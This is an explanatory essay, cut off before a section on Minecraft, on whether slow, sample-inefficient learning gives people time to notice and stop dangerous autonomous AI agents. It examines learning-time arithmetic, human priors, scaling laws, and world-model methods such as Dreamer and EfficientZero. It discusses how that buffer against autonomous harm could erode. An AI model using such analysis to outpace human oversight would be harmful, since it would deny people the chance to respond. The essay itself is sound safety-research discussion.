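# Is sample inefficiency a durable safety buffer for autonomous learning agents?

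## What is the argument that slow learning protects us?

A learner is sample efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of performance. People are sample efficient at many things. Transformer's 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its driverless cars. Machines that learn by practice have usually been sample inefficient. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) says they typically need millions of interactions, whereas animals can often learn complex behaviour from relatively few.

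Some researchers take a little comfort from slow learning. If an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) had to practise a dangerous skill in the real world a very large number of times before becoming good at it, people would have time to notice and respond. Slow learning would then act as a safety buffer, meaning a limit that delays or prevents dangerous behaviour even though nobody designed it for that purpose. However, nobody has committed to keeping learning algorithms slow.

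The clearest published statement of this argument is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on learning by trial and error. They want machines to learn more from experience, and they argue that human writing is running out as a source of improvement and that the next generation of agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One safety benefit they list is that advances relying on physical experience can't happen faster than the actions they depend on. A new drug, for example, needs real-world trials that nobody can complete overnight, even if AI helped design the drug. They write that this "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement".

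Silver and Sutton claim only that the need for physical experience "may" slow an agent's self-improvement where progress depends on it. They don't claim that it limits the harm an agent could do at a given level of skill. They also concede that learning from experience will increase certain risks, because agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might go from human level to far beyond it, describes a stronger version of the argument, called the "Embodied Bottleneck". In this version, systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If they do learn to, they will have to check those concepts against physical reality, which could slow the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science. The report leaves open whether such bottlenecks would halt progress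 or only slow it.

### Some vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself and becoming more likely to repeat the moves that led to wins. A real trial is one attempt in the actual environment where the agent will use the skill, not a simulated or imagined attempt. For a program that tunes a particle accelerator, a real trial is an adjustment to the running machine, and each one uses scarce beam time (*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, 2026).

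A world model predicts the results of an action, so an agent can practise or plan without acting. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that, before recommending a local gym, predicts how the recommendation would change a user's heart rate and sleep. A prior is what a learner expects about a task before its first trial. The teenager learning to drive has a large one from years of watching traffic and judging distances, and the 20 hours do not include those years.

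Language models get much of their prior from pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, which uses general data and comes before developers adapt a model to particular tasks. A model that has read a large part of the public web has met thousands of explanations of how to sort a list before anyone asks it to sort one. After pretraining, a model can adapt through in-context learning or weight updates. In-context learning uses the information in the model's working input and doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A model that sees three correctly filed invoices can file a fourth, but it no longer has those examples in the next conversation. A weight update is a lasting change that training makes to those numbers. For example, a developer can train the model on ten thousand filed invoices so that it no longer needs examples. *Sample-Efficient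 Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) combines the two methods. A language agent gathers experience and learns from it in context to make better decisions, and training then writes those decisions into the weights without further interaction with the environment.

### What counts as one sample?

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls an algorithm sample efficient if it gets the most out of every sample. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter measure, sample complexity, which is the smallest number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how good the learner has to be. An attacker who is content to succeed one time in fifty may need far less practice than one who must succeed every time.

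The formula makes "sample" look more precise than it is. Researchers use the word for a game frame, an action, a whole episode, a token (a word or part of a word processed by a language model) or a laboratory experiment. One hour of a video game that runs at 60 frames a second contains 216,000 frames, 54,000 actions if the agent acts on every fourth frame, and six episodes if each game lasts ten minutes. Counting the machine's experience in frames and a person's in hours will make the machine look hopelessly inefficient, however efficiently it learns.

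The choice between counting episodes and counting updates also matters when comparing machines. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) includes a comparison in which every method had a budget of 50,000 episodes. One configuration gathered 5,000 new episodes before each update to its behaviour, so it made ten updates. Another method reused its old experience and updated after every episode, so it made 50,000. The second method therefore had 5,000 times as many updates as the first from the same number of episodes.

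The ranking of algorithms changes most when learning is measured in time. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared three standard algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC, which stores and reuses past experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. But PPO often reached competitive performance in less time, because it ran in many copies of the simulator at once. The comparison used each algorithm's customary setup, and SAC and TD-MPC2 might benefit from more parallel simulation than they usually get. Even so, the algorithm that generally needed the most interactions was often the quickest to become useful, which matters because a safety buffer depends on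 time rather than the number of interactions.

### Six premises

Step by step, the argument from slow learning to safety runs as follows.

1. Dangerous autonomy requires skills that existing data do not contain.
2. An agent can acquire those skills only by trial.
3. It needs many trials.
4. The trials must be real.
5. Real trials are slow, costly or visible to other people.
6. All of this will stay so.

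If any of these is false for some activity, the buffer is missing or much thinner there, whatever its state elsewhere.

On missing skills, Silver and Sutton argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent has been used up or soon will be, and that new theorems and technologies lie beyond that data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, made a related point to Transformer about AI research: much of the skill is in individuals' heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. These are good arguments about achievements at or beyond the frontier, but a great deal of harm requires only ordinary competence, which is well represented in existing data. The premise that agents lack the data they need is therefore far stronger for inventing a new kind of weapon than for writing a convincing fraudulent email.

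An agent may not need to learn by trial everything it cannot look up. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, argue that a good enough reasoner can often find the answer in observations it already has. Einstein's general relativity, for example, accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory on new data at the eclipse of 1919. The example makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is, because physicists remember the theory that survived and forget others that also fitted the old data. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the need for experiments is a real constraint, but they think it is weaker than it seems.

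There is solid evidence that learning takes many trials when an agent starts from scratch. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the fullest reply to the argument so far, accepts that AI still needs much more data than a human to learn a new skill, but disputes how long that will last.

Sutton insists that the trials must be real. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation needs continual updating. They call this the "big world hypothesis", and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". But a real trial can take place entirely in software, and it can be fast. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from DeepMind, started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a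 hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The checker is also where the program uses its skill, so those attempts were real trials, and each took few resources. Much the same is true of an agent that writes software and runs it.

Learning is slower in physical work than in games. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists reset (putting everything back after an attempt), safety, cost and hardware changes among the constraints on a robot's improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with games in a case study cited by Transformer. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar path, but it has taken them decades because safety and practical considerations limit how quickly each iteration can learn.

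Slow, costly and visible trials also protect us in different ways. A slow trial delays everybody. A costly one deters a small group but does little to stop a state or a rich company. A visible one helps only if somebody is watching and can intervene.

The claim that all of this will stay true is the least secure. Forethought answers that AI systems will become very good at AI research and will then devise a learning algorithm at least as sample efficient as a person, which human brains show is possible. Sutton and Silver, who wrote the "natural brake" passage, are both working on better learners. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Silver's new company aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*).

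### An inefficient learner and a slow world

People in this debate often conflate two claims. One is that the learner is inefficient: it needs many trials where a better learner would need few. The other is that the world is slow, so each trial takes a long time however good the learner is. Research on algorithms can remove the inefficiency, but it can't make a drug trial finish overnight. The brake Silver and Sutton describe depends entirely on the world being slow, so their point would stand even if a discovery cut the number of trials a thousandfold. A simulator of the human body accurate enough to replace the drug trial would undermine it.

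Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why the distinction matters with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. The hour in the shop corresponds to experiments that must be run one after another. According to Transformer, both camps mostly agree that such experiments will cause delays, and that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. They disagree about how much real-world data a learner needs.

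A simple formula keeps the two claims apart:

**T = N / (K × r)**

Here T is the learning time in hours, N the number of real trials the learner needs, K the number of copies learning at once, and r the number of trials each copy completes per hour. N depends mainly on the learner, r mainly on the world, and K largely on how much money is available.

Suppose a skill takes 100,000 real trials of one hour each. One agent working around the clock would need 11.4 years. A thousand copies working in parallel would need 100 hours, or about four days, even though the skill still takes the same number of trials and each trial still takes an hour. By comparison, making a single agent ten times more sample-efficient would still leave a wait of more than a year. So we can know that a machine needs 100,000 trials and still know very little about how long people have to react.

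The arithmetic depends on the copies being able to pool what they learn. A thousand student drivers cannot merge into one expert, but digital systems may be able to. The DeepMind report lists exact copying and the rapid sharing of experience among their advantages over people. The arithmetic also depends on the copies having places to practise. Copies of a software agent need only computers, but robots need bodies and workspaces, and an accelerator laboratory with one machine has K = 1.

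Forethought applies the same reasoning to ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of it. But the recordings show other people's attempts, so they help only an AI that can learn by watching. Reed expects considerable difficulty even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, because it would take months of data to begin and the first round would not work. For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects the AI to shadow the one person who does the job, which returns K to one.

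The formula fails when an agent must wait for the result of one attempt before planning the next, and it leaves out any harm the trials themselves cause. Within those limits, it shows which of its terms each open question about the buffer affects.

| Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Why do machines need more practice than people? | N |
| How do world models reduce the number of real trials? | N, as imagined trials replace real ones |
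| What do pretraining and in-context learning change? | N, through a better prior and adaptation without weight updates |
| How many trials does lasting learning take? | N, for skills the agent keeps |
| Can simulation replace practice in the physical world? | N, since only the trials left over for the real world count |
| Which limits would bind even a perfect learner? | r, and the cases where a larger K does not help |
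| Which dangerous activities require real-world practice? | N, K and r for each activity, including whether N is close to zero |
| Is a slow learner safer than a fast one? | The harm done per trial, which lies outside the formula |
| How long might the protection last? | How quickly N falls and K and r rise |

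## Why do machines need more practice than people?

Driving is the usual example. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by mid-2026. At 25 miles an hour, that is at least 8 million hours, or 400,000 times the 20 hours of practice in Transformer's comparison.

The gap looks similar in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units at once. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level and a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then played against other versions of itself for an estimated 13,300 years of game time. This estimate is calculated from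 the training set-up, in which 12 learners ran for 44 days and each took in about 25,000 new steps a second, with a step covering about 0.37 seconds of play. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) gives a figure of 60,000 years. On either figure, AlphaStar had far more practice than a person, who can become competitive in well under a year.

A 12-year-old has heard an estimated 100 million words. Leading open language models from 2024 and 2025 trained on about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, or 150,000 to 400,000 times as many if we count each word as one token. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood and that models train on close to a million times as many. That ratio holds only for a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens, near the top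 of the range Patel gives.

The language comparison doesn't hold performance fixed. Training on trillions of tokens gave the model a breadth of knowledge that no 12-year-old or adult has. We don't know how many tokens a model would need to learn only what a 12-year-old knows.

All of these comparisons also measure experience rather than elapsed time. AlphaStar learned very inefficiently, but it completed its 13,300 years of self-play in 44 days, so its inefficiency did not protect human players' rankings for long. A talented beginner who took up the game on the day its training started would probably have lost to it six weeks later.

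### What people bring to a new task

The teenager's prior knowledge comes from about 16 years of life, or roughly 90,000 waking hours. Counting those hours shrinks the driving gap from a factor of 400,000 to about 90. Patel, who includes Tesla's data as well as Waymo's, still estimates a gap of a thousand to ten thousand times or more after counting those years.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such priors help. They built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made versions that hid what the objects were but kept the same rules and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

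| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Appearances misled (coins and ice cream killed the player) | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 minutes |
| Background textures hid where the player could walk or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| The same textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
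| All of these visual cues disappeared together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and they moved almost at random. So many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they could only do it by memorising the game.

The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects meant, where they were or what the player could do with them made no significant difference to the agent, which had no expectations about these things. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of interactions it needed. Its type of neural network does have one prior expectation built in, that a pattern means the same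 thing wherever it appears on the screen.

The experiment shows that priors matter a great deal, but they don't account for the whole gap. In a first trial with a simple game, people made about 3,000 inputs a minute. At that rate, the 20 minutes that people without visual cues averaged is about 60,000 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million to finish the simpler game, so these people were still about 65 times as efficient, on a harder task. Some of that advantage also comes from prior knowledge, since they still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the player left. The 20-minute average probably overstates their efficiency too, because it leaves out the people who quit.

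Researchers can also approach the question from the other side and give a machine the priors. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a game-playing program called EMPA. It assumes from the start that the world consists of objects, that some of them chase or flee, and that things happen when objects touch. It scores each possible set of rules θ with Bayes' rule:

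**p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ)**

In words, a set of rules becomes more probable the better it predicts what EMPA has seen. EMPA then seeks out pairs of objects that it hasn't yet seen collide, and plans by simulating the most probable rules. The researchers gave every set of rules the same starting probability p(θ), so all of EMPA's prior knowledge about the rules lies in which ones it can express. That still leaves more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules for games with ten kinds of object.

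The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured efficiency by both the share of levels won and the number won per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on Zelda, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

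However, EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas DDQN had to learn from the screen. It also expressed its guesses in the language the games' designers had used to write the rules, so the true rules were nearly always among its candidates. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. But the result does show that a good prior can cut the number of trials a thousandfold. N, and with it the safety buffer, can therefore fall sharply in any activity for which somebody, or some earlier training, supplies the right assumptions.

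A common explanation for human priors is that evolution served as pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small. It holds about 3 gigabytes by Patel's count, or under one if we store each of its 3 billion base pairs in two bits, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network. But a tiny prior can still greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. EMPA's assumptions, for example, would fit on a few pages.

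Patel has a better objection. If the early trillions of tokens only make up for what people inherit and absorb in childhood, a pretrained model should need no more practice than an educated adult to learn its next skill. Patel argues that it needs far more. An adult who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill for worked examples and marking schemes, and a model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. For safety, the amount of training the next skill takes matters more than the amount all the earlier ones took. But Patel's evidence is thin, because it comes largely from the job advertisements of data suppliers. These show what companies find worth buying, which may be much more than the minimum a model needs. Pretrained models can also learn some things in context, such as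 a new notation, from a single example.

### How much does a child take in?

Children may have more data than the word count suggests, because they also see, hear and touch. In a much-repeated 2024 estimate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by 16,000 waking hours, and found that a four-year-old has received about 1.15 petabytes through the eyes. That is about 57 times the size of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which takes up about 20 terabytes.

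LeCun's estimate of 80 bits a second for each fibre is probably too high, since measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10. The two eyes also see largely the same scene. With both corrections, a 12-year-old has received roughly 300 terabytes. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 20 terabytes of information once we discount the predictable parts of the text, so the child has still received about 15 times as much.

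Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks such totals mean very little. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen points out that most of what reaches the eye is predictable from what came just before, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Patel tries to count only what a model would treat as tokens, and estimates that a person senses tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood. By that count, the model has had about a thousand times as much data as the person. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, almost entirely because they treat repetition differently.

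Blind people provide a better test. Vision supplies most of the data that reaches the brain, more than 99% by a rough estimate from Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI. Yet people born blind are as capable as anyone else, except at things that require sight. So a huge volume of visual data can't be what makes people learn quickly. Blind children still have touch, sound, movement and people who teach them, and it isn't clear from this argument how much those contribute. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in even fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and they too are fully intelligent.

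Children also choose what to examine, whereas developers choose a model's pretraining data. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer. Branwen doubts that this explains much, because children often choose badly. They will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

The human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between its neurons. Outsiders guess that the largest language models have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse does roughly the job of a parameter, which is a very loose assumption, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models. Larger models learn more from each example, so size might explain part of why machines need more practice than people.

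Researchers at DeepMind gave this a formula in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters here (not the number of trials, as in T = N / (K × r)), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Because the formula adds these penalties, a developer can keep the same loss by offsetting a larger data penalty with a smaller size penalty.

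Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in 2024, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a size penalty of 0.081, a data penalty of 0.075 and a loss of about 1.97. A model ten times larger would have a size penalty of 0.037, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.120. That would require about 390 billion tokens, or 3.6 times less data. Since training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, the larger model would need about 2.8 times as much.

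The returns then diminish quickly. A model with 100 trillion parameters, about one per synapse, would need 210 billion tokens. An infinitely large one would need 188 billion, which is only 7.4 times less than Chinchilla and still almost 1,900 times what a 12-year-old has heard. Patel, using the original coefficients, got a factor of about ten instead of 7.4 and concluded that people must be on a different scaling curve.

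In reply, Branwen argues that the formula describes one training recipe. Chinchilla's designers wanted the lowest loss for a given amount of computation and weren't trying to save data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) supports this reply. It fixed the amount of data and let computation grow. Its recipe was to repeat the same text, use heavy regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from memorising), make the models larger and combine several trained separately. It estimates that, with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation, this recipe would match a baseline with 5.17 times as much data. A single model, trained afterwards and eight times smaller than the combination, kept 83% of the benefit of combining. In a separate test on mathematical text, the paper's methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as the usual approach of continuing to pretrain.

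Two hundred million tokens is Patel's estimate of the language a person meets by adulthood, so this experiment used a human amount of data. The gain is real, and the researchers predict that it will persist with more data, but it is a factor of 5 to 17 and the gap is a factor of many thousands. Loss may also be the wrong measure to compare, because next-token prediction isn't what people learn so efficiently. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it is far worse than they are at nearly everything else.

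### What the disagreement means for the buffer

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a much better learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. His evidence, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learner built from about 100 million repeating units. A single brain design, simple enough for a small genome to specify, enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He guesses that a machine using such an algorithm could train from scratch to human level on one consumer gaming chip. He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

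If Byrnes is right, slow learning could protect people well for years and then stop doing so almost at once. People couldn't predict the change from the current rate of improvement, because the new algorithm wouldn't be an improved version of the current ones. Limits on large data centres would hardly help either, since he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. Even an efficient learner would still have to wait for slow real-world processes, such as drug trials, which would take as long as before.

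The brain proves that efficient learning is possible. Albert Gu draws the same conclusion in *More learning, less data*, though he leaves open whether the efficiency comes from the algorithm, the objective, the architecture or some combination. But that doesn't show who will work out how to achieve it, or when. Byrnes expects language models to be at most a useful tool in the search, whereas Forethought expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain.

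Bouchard starts from the same gap and counts data efficiency among six unsolved problems in basic research, along with continual learning and generalisation. Bouchard argues that language models have made no progress on any of them and that human-level AI is therefore very unlikely within five to ten years of late 2025, so the buffer would last at least into the 2030s. Byrnes has said that the two positions are compatible, since both hold that something fundamental is missing, and his own guess for human-level AI was 5 to 25 years. But Bouchard also says that nobody can predict progress in basic science, which makes the delay hard to rely on. An agent can also be dangerous without being efficient or general. AlphaStar, for example, reached Grandmaster level even though data efficiency was still unsolved.

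Byrnes's critics think that most of the gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons, which set educated people against blank networks, children with five senses against models that only read, and large brains against networks small enough to run in a car. They expect developers to close most of the remaining gap with more computation, through larger models, repeated passes over the same data and practice inside world models. If so, the buffer will shrink gradually and unevenly, at a rate that depends largely on the price of computing. The critics see some benefit in this unevenness, because people might get superhuman AI programmers well before they get agents that remember everything that happens to them.

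Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's data is unfair, but he argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, then give it 30 hours in a car and get a competent driver. If that were possible, he says, someone would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. One critic answered that a greatly enlarged version of an existing learner might become competent with about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at 60%. The enlarged learner would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a Tesla. Two years is still about 600 times a teenager's 30 hours, so the critic concedes much of Byrnes's point.

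Branwen blames a shortage of computing power more than any need for real experience. AlphaGo learned the board game Go from about 30 million games. The world has about 30 million Go players and a game takes about two hours, so if they all played, they could produce that many games in under a day. The number of games therefore doesn't show, as people sometimes conclude, that AlphaGo could never have become superhuman by playing against humans. With more computation, the program could also learn the rules from a few hundred or a few thousand real games and do the rest of its practice internally. Branwen suspects that enormous models trained on small amounts of text would generalise much as people do, but nobody has tested this at anything like the proposed size.

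The evidence best supports the critics on the most extreme ratios of machine to human practice, which shrink a great deal once people's prior knowledge is counted. But it doesn't support their confidence that little of the gap remains. People playing the hardest version of Dubey's game still learned far faster than the agent, and no published training method comes close to a child's efficiency in learning language.

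Byrnes also objects to the idea of using more computation to gain sample efficiency. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games of self-play. Suppose, he says, that it needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900 internally. He would still want to know about the 40 million when comparing it with a brain, and that seems right. But anyone relying on slow learning as a safety buffer would have had only the 100 real games in which to notice the system learning.

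## How do world models reduce the number of real trials?

Byrnes imagined a program that plays 100 real games and simulates millions more. The Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and others have developed since 2019, work in much the same way. They use real experience to learn a world model and do most of their practice inside it. The idea is older than deep learning. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict the controller's next inputs from its past inputs and actions.

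### How Dreamer practises in imagination

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It repeats the following loop.

1. The program acts in the real environment and stores what it sees, what it does and what rewards it gets.
2. An encoder compresses each image into a short code. This code and a running memory of earlier codes and actions make up the hidden state, which is the program's summary of its situation.
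3. The world model learns to predict the next code from the memory and the latest action, without seeing the next image. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder has to rebuild the image from the hidden state, so the code can't leave out too much.
4. The program goes back to a stored moment and imagines a different future from there. The actor, a network that chooses actions, picks one. The world model predicts the next hidden state and reward, and the actor picks again, for 15 steps. No images are needed, which keeps this fast.
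5. A critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, learns from these imagined runs. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that did better than the critic expected.
6. The improved actor returns to the real environment and gathers new experience, including experience of situations that the world model got wrong.

The actor and critic learn from an estimate of future reward called the return:

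**Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]**

Here rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, and cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The critic's estimate of the next state's value is vₜ₊₁ (the paper prints vₜ, but vₜ₊₁ is the standard indexing), and Rₜ₊₁ is the return calculated from the rest of the imagined run. The setting λ controls how much weight Rₜ₊₁ gets relative to vₜ₊₁. At the last imagined step there is no run left, so the return is the critic's estimate.

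Suppose an imagined step brings no reward, the critic values the next state at 10, and the return calculated from the rest of the imagined run is 12. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, so the return for this step is 0.997 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 12), or about 11.9. This discount gives an effective horizon of roughly 333 steps, but DreamerV3 imagines only 15, so the critic has to estimate the rewards after that.

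In the Atari test described below, DreamerV3 trains on each real step about 128 times. If it starts a 15-step imagined run each time, it takes about 1,900 imagined steps for every real one, or about 190 million over the 100,000 real actions it is allowed. The whole process takes a few hours on one graphics chip.

Hafner and colleagues also found that DreamerV3 needed less real experience when it had a larger network or trained more per real step. In a set of 3D maze tasks, it did better after 100 million frames than two earlier programs did after a billion, although the designers of those programs weren't trying to save data. The number of real trials a learner needs, N, therefore depends partly on the price of computing, as Byrnes's critics expect.

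The method has also become more general. The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, such as moving simulated limbs. The second surpassed human scores on Atari games. It replaced the first version's continuous codes with discrete ones, a change that *MuDreamer* (2024) credits with improving its performance. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them.

### Searching before each move

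DreamerV3 uses its world model only for practice, and its actor chooses real actions without planning ahead. EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses its model to plan before each move. It descends from AlphaZero, which was given the rules, but it has to learn how its environment works.

The program first draws a set of candidate actions. In continuous control tasks, it takes some from its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and some from a flattened version of that policy, which gives unlikely actions more of a chance. It then uses the world model to simulate what would follow each candidate. After a few simulations, it drops the worse half and runs more simulations on the rest, so eight candidates become four, then two, then one. The program takes the remaining action in the real environment and trains its policy to choose such actions without searching.

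Search also helps the program get more from old experience. Suppose that early in training it reached a good position in a game, moved left and lost. The stored record makes the position look bad, but only because the player was bad. EfficientZero V2 later returns to that position and searches again with its current model and policy. If moving right now leads to a win, the program raises its estimate of the position and learns to move right. To get the new estimate, it averages the values found along the branches of the search:

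**V(s) = (V₁(s) + V₂(s) + … + V_N(s)) / N**

Here N is the number of simulations, and each Vₙ(s) combines the predicted rewards along one branch with the estimated value of the state where the branch ends. This way, the program can keep learning from the same real trial as it improves. With budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 real interactions, EfficientZero V2 did better than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks.

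### The record on two hours of Atari

The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. To make games comparable, researchers convert each score as follows:

**normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)**

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1.

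| Program | How it saves real play | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Practises inside a model that predicts the game | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Searches with a learned model and re-analyses old play | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF (2023) | Trains a much larger network heavily on stored play | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Improves the search and the re-analysis | 2.43 | 1.29 |

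In 2021 EfficientZero came close to the results of DQN, DeepMind's original Atari program, using 500 times fewer frames than the 200 million DQN had needed six years earlier. Comparisons with other programs slightly favor EfficientZero because, as Hafner and colleagues point out, it restarted levels early to get more varied experience.

World models don't account for all of the reduction in real trials. BBF doesn't plan or practise in imagination, yet it had a higher average score than EfficientZero. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) cites BBF as evidence that a larger network was a main cause of the gains. All these programs do far more computation per real step than older ones did.

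Performance also varies widely between games, which an average doesn't show. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games and fell short in the other 11. A few games with low human scores can greatly raise the average. In Breakout, random play scores 2 and the human reference player 30. DreamerV3 reached 384 in a separate test with 200 million frames, for a normalised score of 13.6. In a 26-game average, one such result counts as much as matching the human in more than 13 games. The reference player is also not an expert, since the Breakout record is 864.

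These methods fail when rewards are rare, as in the game Private Eye. The human player scored about 70,000, while EfficientZero V2 scored about 100, a normalised score of 0.001. A program that has never found a reward can't learn to predict one, and practising for longer in imagination won't help because the imagined game contains no rewards either. More real play may not help much. MuZero, which EfficientZero was based on, also scored 100 after 200 million frames, 500 times the Atari 100k budget. DreamerV3 scored 26,432 with the same number of frames, still well under half the human score.

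World models therefore weaken the safety buffer mainly in activities that give frequent feedback, where the number of real trials can fall several-hundredfold. The number hardly changes where success is rare and the agent gets no sign of progress along the way. An agent that already knows roughly what success looks like avoids much of this problem, but it has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than its own practice.

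### Learning Minecraft from recordings

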